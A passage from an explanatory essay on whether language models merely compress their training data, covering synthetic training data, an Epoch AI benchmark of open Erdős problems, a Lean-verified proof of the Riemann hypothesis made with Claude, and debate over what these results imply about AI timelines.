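| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.24 |
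| 100 | 10.0 | 1.28 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression and found that keeping the data also prevented collapse in small language models. But the error in the right-hand column never falls below its starting value. Invented people provide no new information about real ones, so accumulating data explains why model-written text does little harm, but not why anyone would train on it.

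### What developers do with model-written text

Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that the smaller Llama 3 models improved when trained on code written by the largest one, which has 405 billion weights. When the largest model trained on its own code, it gained nothing and sometimes got worse. The engineers then ran the code and used the results to correct it, which made the data useful. Running a program shows whether it works, which is information the model that wrote it may not have had. In requential coding, the teacher's choices supply information in the same way.

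Language models wrote about 40% of the tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model released in December 2024. Phi-4 beat its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 got about 3% right and GPT-4o got 39%.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that a model remembered more when it trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a Wikipedia text than when it trained ten times on the same text. The rewritten versions raised accuracy on short factual questions from about 24% to 29%. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used an earlier model, o3, to write a curriculum for teaching GPT-5 difficult subjects.

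Companies publish fewer details about their newest systems. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes the model behind a geometry result in May as a general-purpose reasoning model but doesn't say what data it was trained on. Even so, companies now train new models on the output of old ones, so the models have passed Chiang's test as he first stated it.

They have not clearly met his stricter condition, that the output be as good as the input. Developers choose, check and rewrite the text before they use it, so its quality comes partly from their work. A small model that learns from a large one also meets the condition too easily, because the large one is more capable. Comparing phi-4 with its teacher gives better evidence, and the result varies by subject. Lossy compression poorly describes how these systems handle mathematics, where a checker can repair errors, but it still fits their memory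 for obscure facts.

### Sixty-eight open problems

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, it can't have copied the solution from its training data. But announcements by AI companies are weak evidence of how often this happens. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a lecture that summer: companies announce successes and not failures, and they often don't disclose how much they spent or how far people steered the model.

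Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Bloom is a mathematician who runs a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems in the catalogue that were still open in August 2026. He wanted problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but not the internet.

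OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The comparison slightly favoured Astra, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices and the software counted its spending at about half the true rate. Its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which cost $405. Based on two solutions from 68 attempts at $300 each, they put the expected cost of solving one such problem at about $10,000.

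They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, solved none of them.

One of the five goes back to 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two have this property, so with four numbers you can use 1, 2, 4 and 8. You can also use 3, 5, 6 and 7, which lowers the largest number from 8 to 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

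A model reciting one hidden solution would give the same argument every time. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions to one problem contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to another also contain three.

By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The release followed no fixed protocol, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett describes running the release's Lean proofs through a checker and finding them internally consistent. Results that OpenAI published only as ordinary papers remain unconfirmed until mathematicians have checked them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report of 8 October that the company had withdrawn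 some of the preprints.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. He did not publish an ordinary paper because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

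Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. So volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the standard library's version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced the result a day after the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof's main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

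The proof can't be a copy, since nobody had published one. Alpöge and Claude produced it together, whereas Epoch's runs were the work of a machine alone. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relied on a calculus technique that doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, his own contribution was to replace that technique with a series of transformations, while Claude calculated the length the series needed and did much of the remaining work. He says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

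Nobody else understands the whole proof either. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that it isn't a proof at all, because a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their objection is about what mathematics is for, and it gives no reason to doubt that Claude helped establish a result nobody had been able to establish before.

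### Where the proofs came from

Pretraining may already have captured the structure that these proofs needed. OpenAI's geometry result is the best evidence for this. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with many more pairs, using number theory that specialists in that field knew well. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) note in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". On this explanation, a model that has compressed geometry and number theory well enough already holds the connection between them, and later training only makes that connection easier to retrieve.

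However, Epoch's results show that training on published mathematics isn't enough, since the four models that solved nothing had presumably trained on much the same literature as Astra. Astra may have had better pretraining or more reinforcement learning, and nobody can credit its solutions to compression without knowing which.

Others put more weight on search and verification. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and the model finds each one in one try out of eight. It would need about 10⁹⁰ tries if it could check only the finished proof, but about 800 if it could check each step. Lean can check each step, but not whether a correct step leads anywhere useful. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more". Tsimerman, who worked on the checked version of the geometry proof, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can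 try all known methods and keep going for longer than people can. But retries alone can't explain the successes. Making three attempts instead of one adds fewer than two bits of information, so most of the ability has to be present within a single attempt.

Interpolation between known results may also reach further than Chiang expected. The geometry proof combines number theory with points in a plane, both familiar, much as Chiang's example combined a lost sock with the style of the Declaration of Independence. Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change in existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem. In August, though, Claude improved a long-standing partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and TechSpot quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as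 saying that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and seemed to have got one.

Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If connecting distant areas counts as interpolation, so does much prize-winning mathematics, and the word no longer describes a limit on what models can do.

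The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence fits a mixture of them. A model needs a large stock of methods, which pretraining supplies, and a way to reject its own mistakes. The proofs rule out the crudest form of the imitation view, that a model can only return blurred versions of its sources, but they don't show how much compression contributed.

### Inferences about timing

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his argument. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium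 enriched to 15%, which isn't a weapon but could soon lead to one. He gives no date and describes the near future as unpredictable.

Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, draws nearly the opposite lesson in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He says that Alpöge's exchanges with Claude show AI working "more like a tool" and help dispel "this idea of the machine god". Understanding AI concludes that nobody knows whether the proof is a sign that superintelligence is close, or whether the ability behind it won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, leaving models that still struggle to plan a wedding.

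Yudkowsky's inference from mathematics to AI research depends heavily on how easy AI research is to check. Sutherland says one independent checker took 28 minutes to go through the Riemann proof. To find out whether a new training method works, engineers have to train models with it, and small differences between models are hard to measure reliably. The inference is plausible for tasks with quick, clear tests, but much weaker where each test takes weeks or people disagree about what counts as success.

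The forecasts give little reason to trust anyone's dates. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it in about 2035. Afterwards, traders on a prediction market put the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5%. Thezvi, who took the proof fairly calmly, called the jump an overreaction.

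The compression argument can't supply a date either, because it is about information, not computing time. A very short program could list every possible Lean proof in order and print the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. We now know that a proof exists, so this program would eventually stop, and the proof it printed would have low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it was. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could therefore have produced that proof at any time since 1859, but real mathematicians and computers lacked a fast enough way to find one.

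The correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't show when a system will become general or dangerous, since it compares base models that already exist. Predicting a date would also require estimates of how fast log loss will fall, how much reinforcement learning will raise scores without lowering that loss, and what score would mark a system as general or dangerous. None of these estimates can be derived from the link between prediction and compression.
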